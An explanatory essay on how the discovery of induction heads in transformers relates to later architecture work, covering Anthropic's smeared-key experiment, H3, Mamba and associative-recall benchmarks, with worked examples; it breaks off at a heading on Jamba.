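# Did the discovery of induction heads change how transformers are trained and designed?

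## Induction heads, and how to tell whether a finding was used

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, first described these heads. Less than three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked them to a sudden change early in the training of transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out, part by part, what a trained network computes.

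The researchers who described induction heads said they aimed to make AI systems safer, but the finding also had an obvious engineering use. If one simple mechanism accounts for much of what a model gains from its context, a designer can try to build that mechanism in, reduce the compute it needs, or choose training data that makes it form sooner. Designers have since made a number of changes that resemble these, but resemblance alone is little evidence of where an idea came from. To judge these cases, one needs to know what the mechanism requires, how good the evidence for its importance was, and what should count as using the finding.

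### Attention and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and a loss 0.7 nats lower means roughly twice the probability on the correct token.

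A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and a stack of layers adds information to it. A standard layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, which processes each position on its own.

Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*. It converts these dot products into weights that sum to one, with the weight on *j* proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ), and adds the weighted sum of the values to position *i*. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies. An induction head needs this separation because the information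 it uses to choose a position differs from the information it copies from there.

### From [A][B] … [A] to [B]

Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, where A and B are any two tokens. Two heads in different layers combine to predict that B comes next.

At each position, the previous-token head in the earlier layer attends mostly to the position just before and copies over information about the token there. When B follows A, B's position holds both the identity of B and the information that A came before it.

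The induction head, in a later layer, acts at the second A, where its query represents A. Its keys at earlier positions come from what the previous-token head wrote there, so the key at B's position also represents A and matches the query. The head therefore attends to B's position, where its value carries B's identity, and its output raises the probability of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues describe this as shifting the keys by one token, so that a search for A finds the position just after it.

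This procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works on sequences the model has never seen. Olsson and colleagues used this property to define induction heads. They gave models the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row, and called a head an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and made that token more likely (copying). Random tokens have no statistics to memorise, so a head can pass this test only by using the context. The team also saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, that also needs two layers. The earlier head copies the *position* of the previous A, and the later head attends to the position after it.

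### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer transformer, the key at B's position depends only on B and its place in the text. No earlier layer has added information about the preceding token, so no query can single out "the position after A". Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models instead learn a large table of associations. Some are bigrams, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and others are skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token changes what should follow the present one. Many skip-trigrams copy the earlier token, but only to places where the training data made it a plausible successor. The table also produces characteristic errors. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

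Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the informal reason into a theorem. Suppose Alice holds a string of *k* bits, and Bob holds a number *i* and wants the *i*-th bit. If Alice doesn't know *i* and may send only one message, that message must contain at least *k* bits. They then write a sequence that alternates Bob's symbols with Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before every other bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task outputs the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

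A single attention layer, however, computes a ratio of two sums over positions, and each sum splits into terms that depend only on Alice's bits and terms that depend only on Bob's symbols. Alice can send her partial sums, rounded to the model's precision, and Bob can finish the calculation. The length of her message is proportional to *h* × *m* × *p*, where *h* is the number of heads, *m* the size of the vectors and *p* the bits of precision. The message cannot be shorter than *k* bits, so *hmp* must grow in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector size and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

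The theorem concerns models that get every sequence right, and a one-layer model could still do passably on ordinary text. The proof assumes that each key depends on only one position, which matters more to a designer. If the key at B's position also contains information from the token before B, Alice's terms no longer separate from Bob's and the obstacle disappears. Adding one input to the key can therefore replace a whole earlier layer, at least for this purpose.

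### The phase change

In-context learning is a model's improvement from information in its current input, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues defined an in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative for a model that benefits from context, but they and most later authors usually reverse the sign so that higher is better.

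In models with more than one layer, the score stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, rose to roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, which is called the phase change. The loss curve also has a bump there, where the loss fell visibly faster for a short time. The rest of the curve is a smooth, flattening descent. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

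During the phase change, models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs in the opening of *Harry Potter*. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The final score was about the same for a tiny two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters (weights). Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score misses this because it measures the difference between positions 50 and 500. Model size does not affect when induction heads form either. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses two settings, the number of sequences in each training step and their length, to predict the timing in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

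### How strong the evidence was

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and graded their own evidence. Their best evidence came from ablation, which means removing a head from a trained model to see what is lost. In small attention-only models, which have no MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, and they called this evidence strong and causal. In small models with MLPs, ablation showed that induction heads contribute, but they rated the evidence that induction heads contribute the majority only "medium". In another experiment, the smeared-key test, they changed the keys so that even a one-layer model could form induction heads.

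"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its large models and only 14 or 15 snapshots of each training run. The evidence for those models is correlational, because it shows only that induction heads formed as in-context learning improved. The paper also offers an alternative explanation, that the phase change may be when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as one of several results.

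Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, reproduced the phase change in small two-layer models that matched images to labels. They held chosen activations fixed during training and traced the change to three interacting subcircuits. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point because weaker ones compensated, so ablating one head at a time can understate their combined effect. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports results from a much larger model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on recalling a list in order. Removing 50 induction heads lowered the probability of moving on to the correct next item from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 0.90.

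Induction heads ought to copy in order. But in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, depends mainly on a different group, the function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same division in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Removing induction heads worsened the Olsson score more than removing function-vector heads did, while the reverse was true for few-shot performance.

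*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tests the phase change most directly. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters and excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. The model became poor at repeating random sequences, had fewer and weaker induction heads, and never went through the phase change. On 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for an ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt could not contain the right answer, it led by 22.1% to 15.1%. These results suggest that the score rises suddenly because the model learns to copy, which is a large part of predicting text, and that other kinds of in-context learning can develop without copying. A design that favours induction heads should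 then help most with repetition and recall. The experiment does not show that a model can do without induction heads, because some survived.

### Four grades of influence

The clearest case of influence is *documented use*, in which researchers say that induction-head research led them to change a model's design or training. A citation in a list of related work is not enough, because the text has to connect the finding to the change. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) is an example of documented use. It tested training data built around the induction pattern on models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters.

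Researchers can also use the finding as a test task. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example string "baebcabebdea", in which the ordinary induction task is to predict "b", the letter after the last earlier "a". The two-hop version repeats the step from that "b" and arrives at "c". The paper uses such chains to separate what transformers can compute from what other architectures can. The induction task has become a standard one, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) includes it among its worked constructions. A test task can influence design indirectly, when an architecture fails it and the designers look for a fix. The fix counts as documented use of the finding if the designers report that this failure prompted it.

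In *explanation after the fact*, engineers adopt a method for other reasons, and induction-head research later helps explain why it works. Engineers first duplicated a shallow model's layers partway through training to save computation, and first applied the same layers repeatedly to save parameters. Kapl and colleagues later showed that duplication spreads early induction heads through the network. In their duplicated model, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from just four. This may explain why duplication works, but it doesn't show that induction-head research helped invent it.

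The remaining possibility is *independent invention*, a change that does the same job as one suggested by induction-head research but was reached by another route. Dates and stated reasons usually distinguish it from documented use. When a paper gives no reason for a change, the two are harder to tell apart, because ideas also spread through conversation and shared code. It seems right to require evidence before claiming influence, even though this will miss some cases that left no trace.

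These grades don't show whether a change helped, so we also need to ask in each case whether anyone measured a gain. The best evidence is a comparison in which every model gets the same amount of compute, together with an ablation that isolates the change. A higher in-context learning score is not enough, because a model can raise it by getting worse at early tokens. In Kapl and colleagues' comparison, the 3-billion-parameter model with repeated layers improved more between early and late positions than the standard model did, but still had a higher loss at the end of the text. Forming induction heads earlier doesn't always help either. When Aoyama and colleagues made them form earlier by putting more sequences into each training step, the final loss fell up to 64 sequences and rose after that.

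The last question is whether the change reached a large production model, meaning one that a developer trained and released for general use. Many changes help at 100 million parameters but not at 100 billion, and a laboratory that pays for a full training run has a strong reason to leave out anything that doesn't help. Adoption is therefore evidence that a change is useful, but not that it came from the discovery of induction heads, since developers may put an independently invented change in every new model and never adopt one that is documented as using the discovery.

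## Anthropic's smeared-key experiment

Olsson and colleagues redesigned a transformer to test their own claim about induction heads. Induction heads formed as in-context learning rose, but a third factor could have caused both. So they looked for an architectural change that would make induction heads form at a different time, or in a model that normally has none. If the rise in in-context learning shifted with them, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

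Anthropic's researchers had already compared deeper models with one-layer models, which have neither induction heads nor a phase change. They considered this weak evidence because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways. A better test would let a one-layer model form induction heads without giving it anything else that a second layer adds.

### The mixing rule

An induction head needs an earlier layer because its key at B's position must reflect the token before B. That earlier layer's job is so regular that it hardly needs an attention head. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described replacing the attention pattern of a previous-token head with one that always attends one position back. The replacement recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head caused. In *Birth of a Transformer*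 (2023), a two-layer model trained on synthetic data had a first-layer head that always attended to the previous token.

Olsson and colleagues replaced it with a single learned number per head. In their "smeared key" models, head *h* computes its key at position *j* as

*k*ⱼʰ = σ(αʰ) *k*ⱼʰ + (1 − σ(αʰ)) *k*ⱼ₋₁ʰ

The *k* on the left is the new key, and those on the right are the ordinary keys of the current token and the one before it. The head learns αʰ in training, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When σ(αʰ) is close to 1, the head works like an ordinary one, and when it is close to 0, each token's new key is nearly the same as the previous token's ordinary key. The first token has no predecessor and keeps its own key. Queries and values are unchanged. With 12 heads per layer, the change adds only 12 numbers to each layer, and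 each head can learn a different mix.

Engineers had mixed neighbouring positions before, including in vision models. The Chinese company Baichuan later designed a related mechanism that shifts values as well as keys, described in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024).

### One layer completing [A][B] … [A]

Take the five-token text C A B C A, which an induction head should continue with B. Let the ordinary keys be (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The query at the final A is (10, 0, 0), which amounts to a strong search for A. Suppose the head has learned σ(α) = 0.2, so that each new key is one fifth the token's own key and four fifths the previous token's. At B's position this gives

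0.2 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.8, 0.2, 0)

The dot product with the query is 8. The table does the same for every position and converts the dot products into attention weights.

| Position | Token | Ordinary key | Dot product | Attention | Smeared key | Dot product | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.0% | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.0% |
| 2 | A | (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 50.0% | (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 2 | 0.2% |
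| 3 | B | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.0% | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 8 | 99.4% |
| 4 | C | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.0% | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.0% |
| 5 | A | (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 50.0% | (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 2 | 0.2% |

The ordinary head divides its attention between the two As, so its output contains no information about the token after the first A. The smeared head attends almost entirely to B. If the values are the tokens' own vectors, its output is about (0.005, 0.994, 0.001), nearly pure B, so the model can predict B with only one layer.

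The rule has to leave the values unmixed. If they were mixed in the same proportions as the keys, the head would attend to the right position but copy mostly A from it. The key mix also has to favour the previous token. At σ(α) = 0.5, B's position and the two As all have a dot product of 5, so B receives only a third of the attention.

A smeared key is cruder than a real previous-token head because it adds the previous token's information to the current token's. Scherlis reported that a previous-token head copies its information into a separate part of the vector, where the induction head can read it separately from the current token. Suppose the text contains A A B and A comes up again. The second A has the full key (1, 0, 0) and a dot product of 10, against 8 for B, so the head attends to it about seven times as strongly, although A has been followed once by A and once by B.

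A head in a one-layer smeared model also can't match a longer sequence and copy what followed, because each key contains only the token at its position and the one before it. Many induction heads can do this, so that after A B they find an earlier A B and copy the next token. In Redwood's replication, approximating the induction head's attention with single-token matches recovered about 65% of the loss difference from removing the head, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%.

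### What happened in training

The team trained smeared-key models with one and two layers, and trained an ordinary control model in the same way for each. Like the paper's other small models, these models used vectors of 768 numbers and trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens. All the small models saw the same text in the same order, except for a separate set trained on books.

Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning, the one-layer smeared model should go through a phase change, and deeper smeared models might go through theirs earlier. If induction heads were only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

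The one-layer smeared model went through the phase change, but its control did not. Both two-layer models went through it, the smeared one earlier. In the paper's ordinary small models, the phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, somewhat before the 2.5 to 5 billion it gives for models in general. The paper plots the smeared models' progress but gives no token count for them, so it is hard to say precisely how much earlier their change came. The written results describe an earlier rise in deeper models and mention no second rise at the usual time, which fits the first hypothesis better.

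The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the phase change. This can't explain the difference between a smeared model and its control, since both followed the same schedule. A bigger weakness is that the team trained each model only once. Two runs of the same design might differ somewhat in timing, so the two-layer result would be firmer with repeats. The one-layer result is harder to attribute to luck, because ordinary one-layer models don't go through a phase change at all.

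The paper's main text reports that in-context learning formed earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but its description of the models lists smeared keys only at one and two layers. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about models as deep as those companies deploy.

### What else could have moved in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence "medium" for small models and "weak" for large ones. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, meaning that a model needs nothing more elaborate to get that increase. That seems a fair reading. The experiment also counts against the paper's alternative explanation, that the phase change comes from models learning to combine layers, because a one-layer model with smeared keys went through it too.

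In larger models, though, other combinations of heads might form at the same time and produce much of the in-context learning. Anthropic's researchers accepted that induction heads may not fully explain in-context learning in those models. They also noted that the mechanism behind it could change later in training, even while the in-context learning score stays level.

They did not discuss a further possibility. A smeared key gives every head in the layer information about the preceding token, and induction is only one use for that information. A fragment such as "leys" means little without the "Durs" before it. A head that can recognise the pair can pick out an earlier name or technical term more reliably, and so provide better information about the text's subject, without copying whatever followed the current token last time. This too would improve predictions late in a text more than early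 ones, so it would affect the in-context learning score.

In the two-layer model, some of the improvement might also come from extra capacity, because heads in the first layer no longer have to act as previous-token heads and are free to learn something else.

Two further tests would help to separate these explanations. One is to remove the induction heads from a trained smeared model and measure how much in-context learning is lost. The other is to train a control model that mixes in the key from *two* positions back. Its heads would get extra information about nearby tokens, but a search for A would lead them to the token after B, so they would copy the wrong token. The paper's written argument is based on whether and when the phase change occurred, with no discussion of either test. Extra information and spare capacity would be more likely to produce a gradual improvement than a sudden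 one, so induction still looks like the best explanation of the one-layer result. It is less clear how much of the two-layer result induction explains.

### Loss, production and publication

Olsson and colleagues did not claim that smeared keys make a model better overall, which a designer would want to know. They recorded losses throughout training, but their written results don't report whether a smeared model finished with a lower average loss than its control. The rise in in-context learning doesn't show that it did, because the in-context learning score also usually went up when the team removed heads *other* than induction heads from small attention-only models. They attributed that increase to the damaged model becoming worse at ordinary prediction, which left more for the context to supply.

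Even if smeared keys lower the loss, forming induction heads sooner would probably save little in a long training run. The paper estimates that the phase change comes perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training a large model, so skipping the wait could save only about that much, unless the early start has lasting benefits. A worthwhile gain would more likely have to come from what smeared keys let a finished model do, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

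"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not propose the change for production models. It describes the change as a "targeted architectural experiment" and discusses possible implications for safety and the science of how networks learn. This is a documented use of the discovery in a narrow sense, since the understanding of induction heads dictated the change, but the purpose was to test that understanding. Still, anyone who read the paper in March 2022 had a formula simple enough to try in an afternoon and evidence that it made a major step in training happen earlier.

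The paper discusses risks from the models themselves, but not whether publishing such a formula might speed up AI development. Abilities that appear suddenly are hard to prepare for, and in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long input. The paper also considers whether a model might develop its own internal optimisation process, and reports no sign of one.

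Chris Olah, the paper's corresponding author, described Anthropic's general publication policy in an online comment written no later than March 2023. He wrote that the company treated no area of research as automatically safe to publish, and that it weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities. Difficult cases went through a formal review. Olah declined to give details of what the company considered safe and did not mention smeared keys, so it is unclear from the comment whether anyone at Anthropic had seen a risk in this formula.

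Anthropic does not appear to have said anything since about using smeared keys in its Claude models. The company keeps the architecture of those models private and would probably be silent either way, so its silence is not evidence that it doesn't use them.

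## Models without full attention, from H3 to Jamba

Nine months after Anthropic published the smeared-key formula, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo, applied the research on induction heads to designing language models that need little or no attention. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, they found that existing models of this kind failed simple induction tasks, so they designed a new layer, H3, to pass them. Researchers later used the layer, the tasks or both in developing several other models.

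### Why attention is expensive

An attention head compares each token with every token before it. A text of *N* tokens requires about *N*²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. While generating text, a model must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) report in *Jamba* that these take up 128 gigabytes for a text of 256,000 tokens in the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2. The graphics processors they were targeting hold 80 gigabytes.

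A state space model avoids both costs by carrying the past in a memory of fixed size. At each step *i*, it updates the memory *x* with the new input *u* and computes an output *y*:

*x*ᵢ = A *x*ᵢ₋₁ + B *u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = C *x*ᵢ + D *u*ᵢ

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, and the older models use the same matrices at every step. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. In training, a convolution can process a whole text of *N* tokens at once, with computation proportional to *N* log *N*. By 2022 such models did well on audio and time series but were still well behind transformers on language.

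### Two tasks that older models failed

Fu and colleagues suspected that the older models lacked particular abilities, and tested for them with two small tasks related to Olsson and colleagues' work. In the induction task, a special token appears within a random 30-token sequence and again at its end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. Associative recall requires the model to remember several pairs. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it has to answer 2.

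A two-layer attention model scored 100% on both tasks. S4D, a standard state space model, scored 35.6% on induction and 86.0% on recall. Gated State Spaces, a model designed for language, scored 6.8% and 78.0%. Random guessing would score 5% and 25%.

To justify the tasks, Fu and colleagues cited Olsson and colleagues for the claim that the ability to solve variants of them accounts for most in-context learning in transformers. Olsson and colleagues were less confident when they rated their own evidence. Still, the tasks can expose a real weakness in a model even if they matter less than Fu and colleagues thought.

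### How H3 passes them

From these failures, Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models couldn't reliably do two things: remember the token that follows a particular event, and compare tokens in different places. H3 supplies both. It starts with a query, key and value at each position, as attention does, and in its simplest form combines them as

output = Q ⊙ diag(shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. "Shift" and "diag" are two state space models. The shift model moves information forward by a position or more, and the diagonal model can hold information for the rest of the text.

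Suppose the text is "a 2 c 4 a" and the head responsible for the key "a" has K and Q equal to 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere. The shift is one position, the diagonal model keeps a running total, and *v* is the value vector of the token "2".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted K | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted K ⊙ V | 0 | *v* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
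| Running total | 0 | *v* | *v* | *v* | *v* |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *v* |

The first multiplication stores "2" in the memory because it follows an "a", and blocks everything else. The second outputs the memory's contents only when the current token is "a". The layer scored 100% on induction and 99.8% on recall.

Shifting the keys has the same effect as a previous-token head. The smeared-key formula would produce exactly this shift if σ(α) = 0. H3's shift model can also mix several recent tokens with learned weights, which makes it a short convolution. In Fu and colleagues' proof that H3 can solve recall, each key has its own head. This is easy with the four keys in the proof, but a vocabulary of thousands would need a much larger memory or a way for keys to share it.

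In an appendix to the H3 paper, Fu and colleagues write that research into the mechanisms of transformers informed both H3's design and their choice of tasks. They also sketch a two-layer attention model, based on Olsson and colleagues' account, in which the first layer acts as a shift. But they took H3's multiplications from linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention because it keeps running totals instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The associative recall task was also older, and they cite a 2016 paper for it. Induction-head research probably contributed the idea of combining a shift with a comparison, and a reason to think that such small tasks mattered for language.

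### Perplexity with and without attention

Fu and colleagues then trained 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text, using the same training settings for each. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

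| Model | No attention layers | Two attention layers | All attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | | |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 | |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 | |
| Transformer | | | 20.6 |

Without attention, H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, while Gated State Spaces was 3.4 points behind. This is good evidence that designing for the tasks helped. The task scores are only a rough guide to language modeling performance, however, because Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but predicted text better.

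With two attention layers, one near the start and one in the middle, H3 beat the transformer by one point. The same addition brought Gated State Spaces, which had failed both tasks, almost as far, to 19.8. Once both models had some attention, H3's special design gave it an advantage of only 0.2 points. The attention layers most likely supplied the missing recall, regardless of the other layers' design. Gated State Spaces had already been combined with attention by its own designers, so Fu and colleagues didn't originate the hybrid model.

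The hybrid also did better than transformers in H3's later results. On the Pile, a large public collection of text, its perplexity was 0.9 points lower than a transformer's after 5 billion tokens of training, 0.6 lower after 10 billion and 0.5 lower after 15 billion. With 2.7 billion parameters it reached a perplexity of 5.4, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size, though compute was not matched. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

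Pure H3 did much worse on practical tests than its perplexity suggested. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 125-million-parameter version averaged 40.4% with no examples in the prompt, against 53.9% for the hybrid and about 50% for two public transformers. Although pure H3 had passed both recall tasks almost perfectly, it was still poor at recalling from real text. On ReCoRD, where the answer is a name from the passage the model has just read, it scored 15.8%, against 55.0% for the hybrid.

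### Mamba and the million-token test

Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, tried a different remedy a year later. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argued that H3's multiplications act at single positions and can't adapt to varying distances between the tokens that matter. They wanted the memory itself to respond to what the model was reading. In Mamba, B, C and the size of each update therefore depend on the current token. The simplest case is

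*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ *x*ₜ

where *h* is the memory, *x* the input, and *g* a number between 0 and 1 that the layer calculates from the current token. When *g* is close to 0, the layer ignores the token and keeps its memory. When *g* is close to 1, the token replaces what was there.

Gu and Dao call this selection, and say they based it on intuition from two tasks, induction and selective copying. In selective copying, a model must reproduce 16 tokens scattered among filler in a sequence of 4,096. Putting a selective state space model inside the H3 design raised accuracy on this task from 57.0% to 99.7%, which isolates the effect of selection. This too is documented use, but the idea also had other sources. Gu and Dao point out that the gates of older recurrent neural networks are a special case of selection.

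The two-layer models in the induction test were trained on sequences of 256 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 1,048,576. Mamba answered correctly at every length from 64 tokens up. H3 fell to 80.9% at 512 tokens and 39.5% at 1,024, and ended near chance. Attention did little better. With rotary position encoding, the usual way to represent token positions in a transformer, it scored 83.6% at 512 tokens and 31.3% at 1,024. The best attention variant still fell to 25.4% at 2,048.

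The million-token result shows that Mamba can ignore a great deal of irrelevant text. It is little evidence of how many facts a fixed memory can hold, because the vocabulary had only 16 tokens and the model never needed to remember more than 16 associations, however long the sequence. One would expect such a model to fall short of attention when it has many facts to remember.

Mamba was nevertheless a much better language model than H3. With 2.8 billion parameters and no attention, it averaged 63.3% on a set of common benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for the H3 hybrid of similar size. It kept much of H3's layout, including a short convolution before the main state space model. Gu and Dao describe H3's shift as a standard local convolution that Fu and colleagues had presented in state space terms. If that is right, engineers already knew the part of H3 that most resembles a previous-token head.

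### A harder recall test

H3 did very well on the recall task but poorly at recall in practice. To find out why, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data. They compared transformers with models built from convolutions and multiplications, which need less compute, including H3 and its successor Hyena. The perplexity of these models was up to 2.1 points worse than that of the transformers.

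To find where the gap came from, they picked out tokens that complete a pair that had already appeared in the text, provided the pair was rare in the training data. An example is the second "Rice" in a text about Tim Rice. The model can't have memorised such pairs well, so it must use the earlier occurrence to predict the token. These tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average.

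Recall tokens account for most of the gap between attention and H3 with 168 million parameters, though they make up only 6.4% of all tokens. H3's loss on them was 1.91 nats, against 0.77 for attention, while its loss on all other tokens was 2.53, against 2.52. Weighted by frequency, recall tokens add 0.064 × 1.14 ≈ 0.073 nats to the gap and the others add 0.936 × 0.01 ≈ 0.009, so recall explains nearly nine tenths of it. For the larger H3 model, the share was 65.8%. Increasing model size did little to improve recall. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted the recall tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times as large.

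Simran Arora and colleagues blamed the old test. Each sequence had only one query, always at the end, and the vocabulary had fewer tokens than the model's vectors had dimensions. Ordinary text requires many recalls, at varying positions and from a large vocabulary. In their replacement, multi-query associative recall, the model reads a list such as "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and must then give the values of A, C, F, E and B in turn. With a vocabulary of 8,192, attention with 64-dimensional vectors solved the task at every length they tried, up to 512 tokens. The convolution models needed vectors with at least about as many dimensions as the sequence had tokens.

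They attribute the difference to the fixed filters in these models. A convolution always gives the same weight to a token ten places back, but the distance to the matching key changes from one recall to the next. A wider model can cover more distances, but the width it needs grows with the length of the text.

The test also pointed to a repair. Simran Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a simple convolution model of about 160 million parameters, and varied which tokens could use them:

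| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Convolutions only | 12.90 |
| Attention at random tokens | 12.13 |
| Attention at tokens that had occurred before | 11.06 |
| Attention at all tokens | 9.57 |
| Transformer | 11.01 |

Using attention only at repeated tokens was enough to match the transformer. Placing it at random helped much less, and at about 360 million parameters it made the model worse. This is strong evidence that recall is a large part of what a few attention layers contribute. They also contribute something else, since attention at all tokens gained another point and a half, mostly outside the recall tokens.

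*Zoology* cites the induction-head papers as the reason designers had come to rely on recall tasks, though it also traces such tasks back to 1969. The discovery of induction heads therefore gave designers a useful target, but for a year they took success on an easy version of it as a sign that their models could match attention.

### How these models recall

A high recall score doesn't show that a model has anything like an induction head. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the internals of small two-layer models trained to recall one of 32 pairs, again with a vocabulary of 8,192.

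They changed the relevant key in the text so that the model could no longer answer, then took the model's activations on the intact text and inserted them at a single position between the two layers. If inserting them at the value's position restores the answer, the first layer must have stored the key there, as a previous-token head does, for the second layer to find, which is induction in the usual sense. If the answer returns only when they are inserted at the final query, the first layer had already retrieved the answer on its own.

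The transformer used induction and gave the right answer almost 100% probability. Based, a model that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, also used induction and gave it up to 98.9%. Mamba reached 90.3% and DeltaNet, another model with a fixed memory, reached 85.3%, but both retrieved the answer in a single layer. Fu and colleagues had built H3's layer for associative recall, but with 8,192 tokens instead of 10, H3 never exceeded 2%.

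A single Mamba layer turned out to work in two steps, a short convolution followed by a state space model. The convolution normally covers four tokens, and recall still worked when Aryaman Arora and colleagues cut this to two. With one token, or no convolution, Mamba failed completely. A two-token window adds the preceding token, the same information that a smeared key adds. In nine of the ten successful models they examined closely, the convolution carried the key's identity past its value to the *next* key. A four-token window ending at that next key includes both the original key and its value, so the state space model can store them as a pair.

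Aryaman Arora and colleagues count this as a form of induction, because the model first associates key with value and then retrieves by key. That is partly a matter of definition, since no attention head is involved. They also tried a task in which the distance between key and value varies. Mamba without its convolution still learned that task, using ordinary two-layer induction.

These were tiny models trained on artificial data. For Mamba models trained on language, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that repeated passages produce similar memory states, but that induction needs a longer context to appear than it does in transformers. Similar states are weaker evidence than an intervention would be, so it is still unclear how much these models depend on the mechanism on real text.

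### Jamba's explanation

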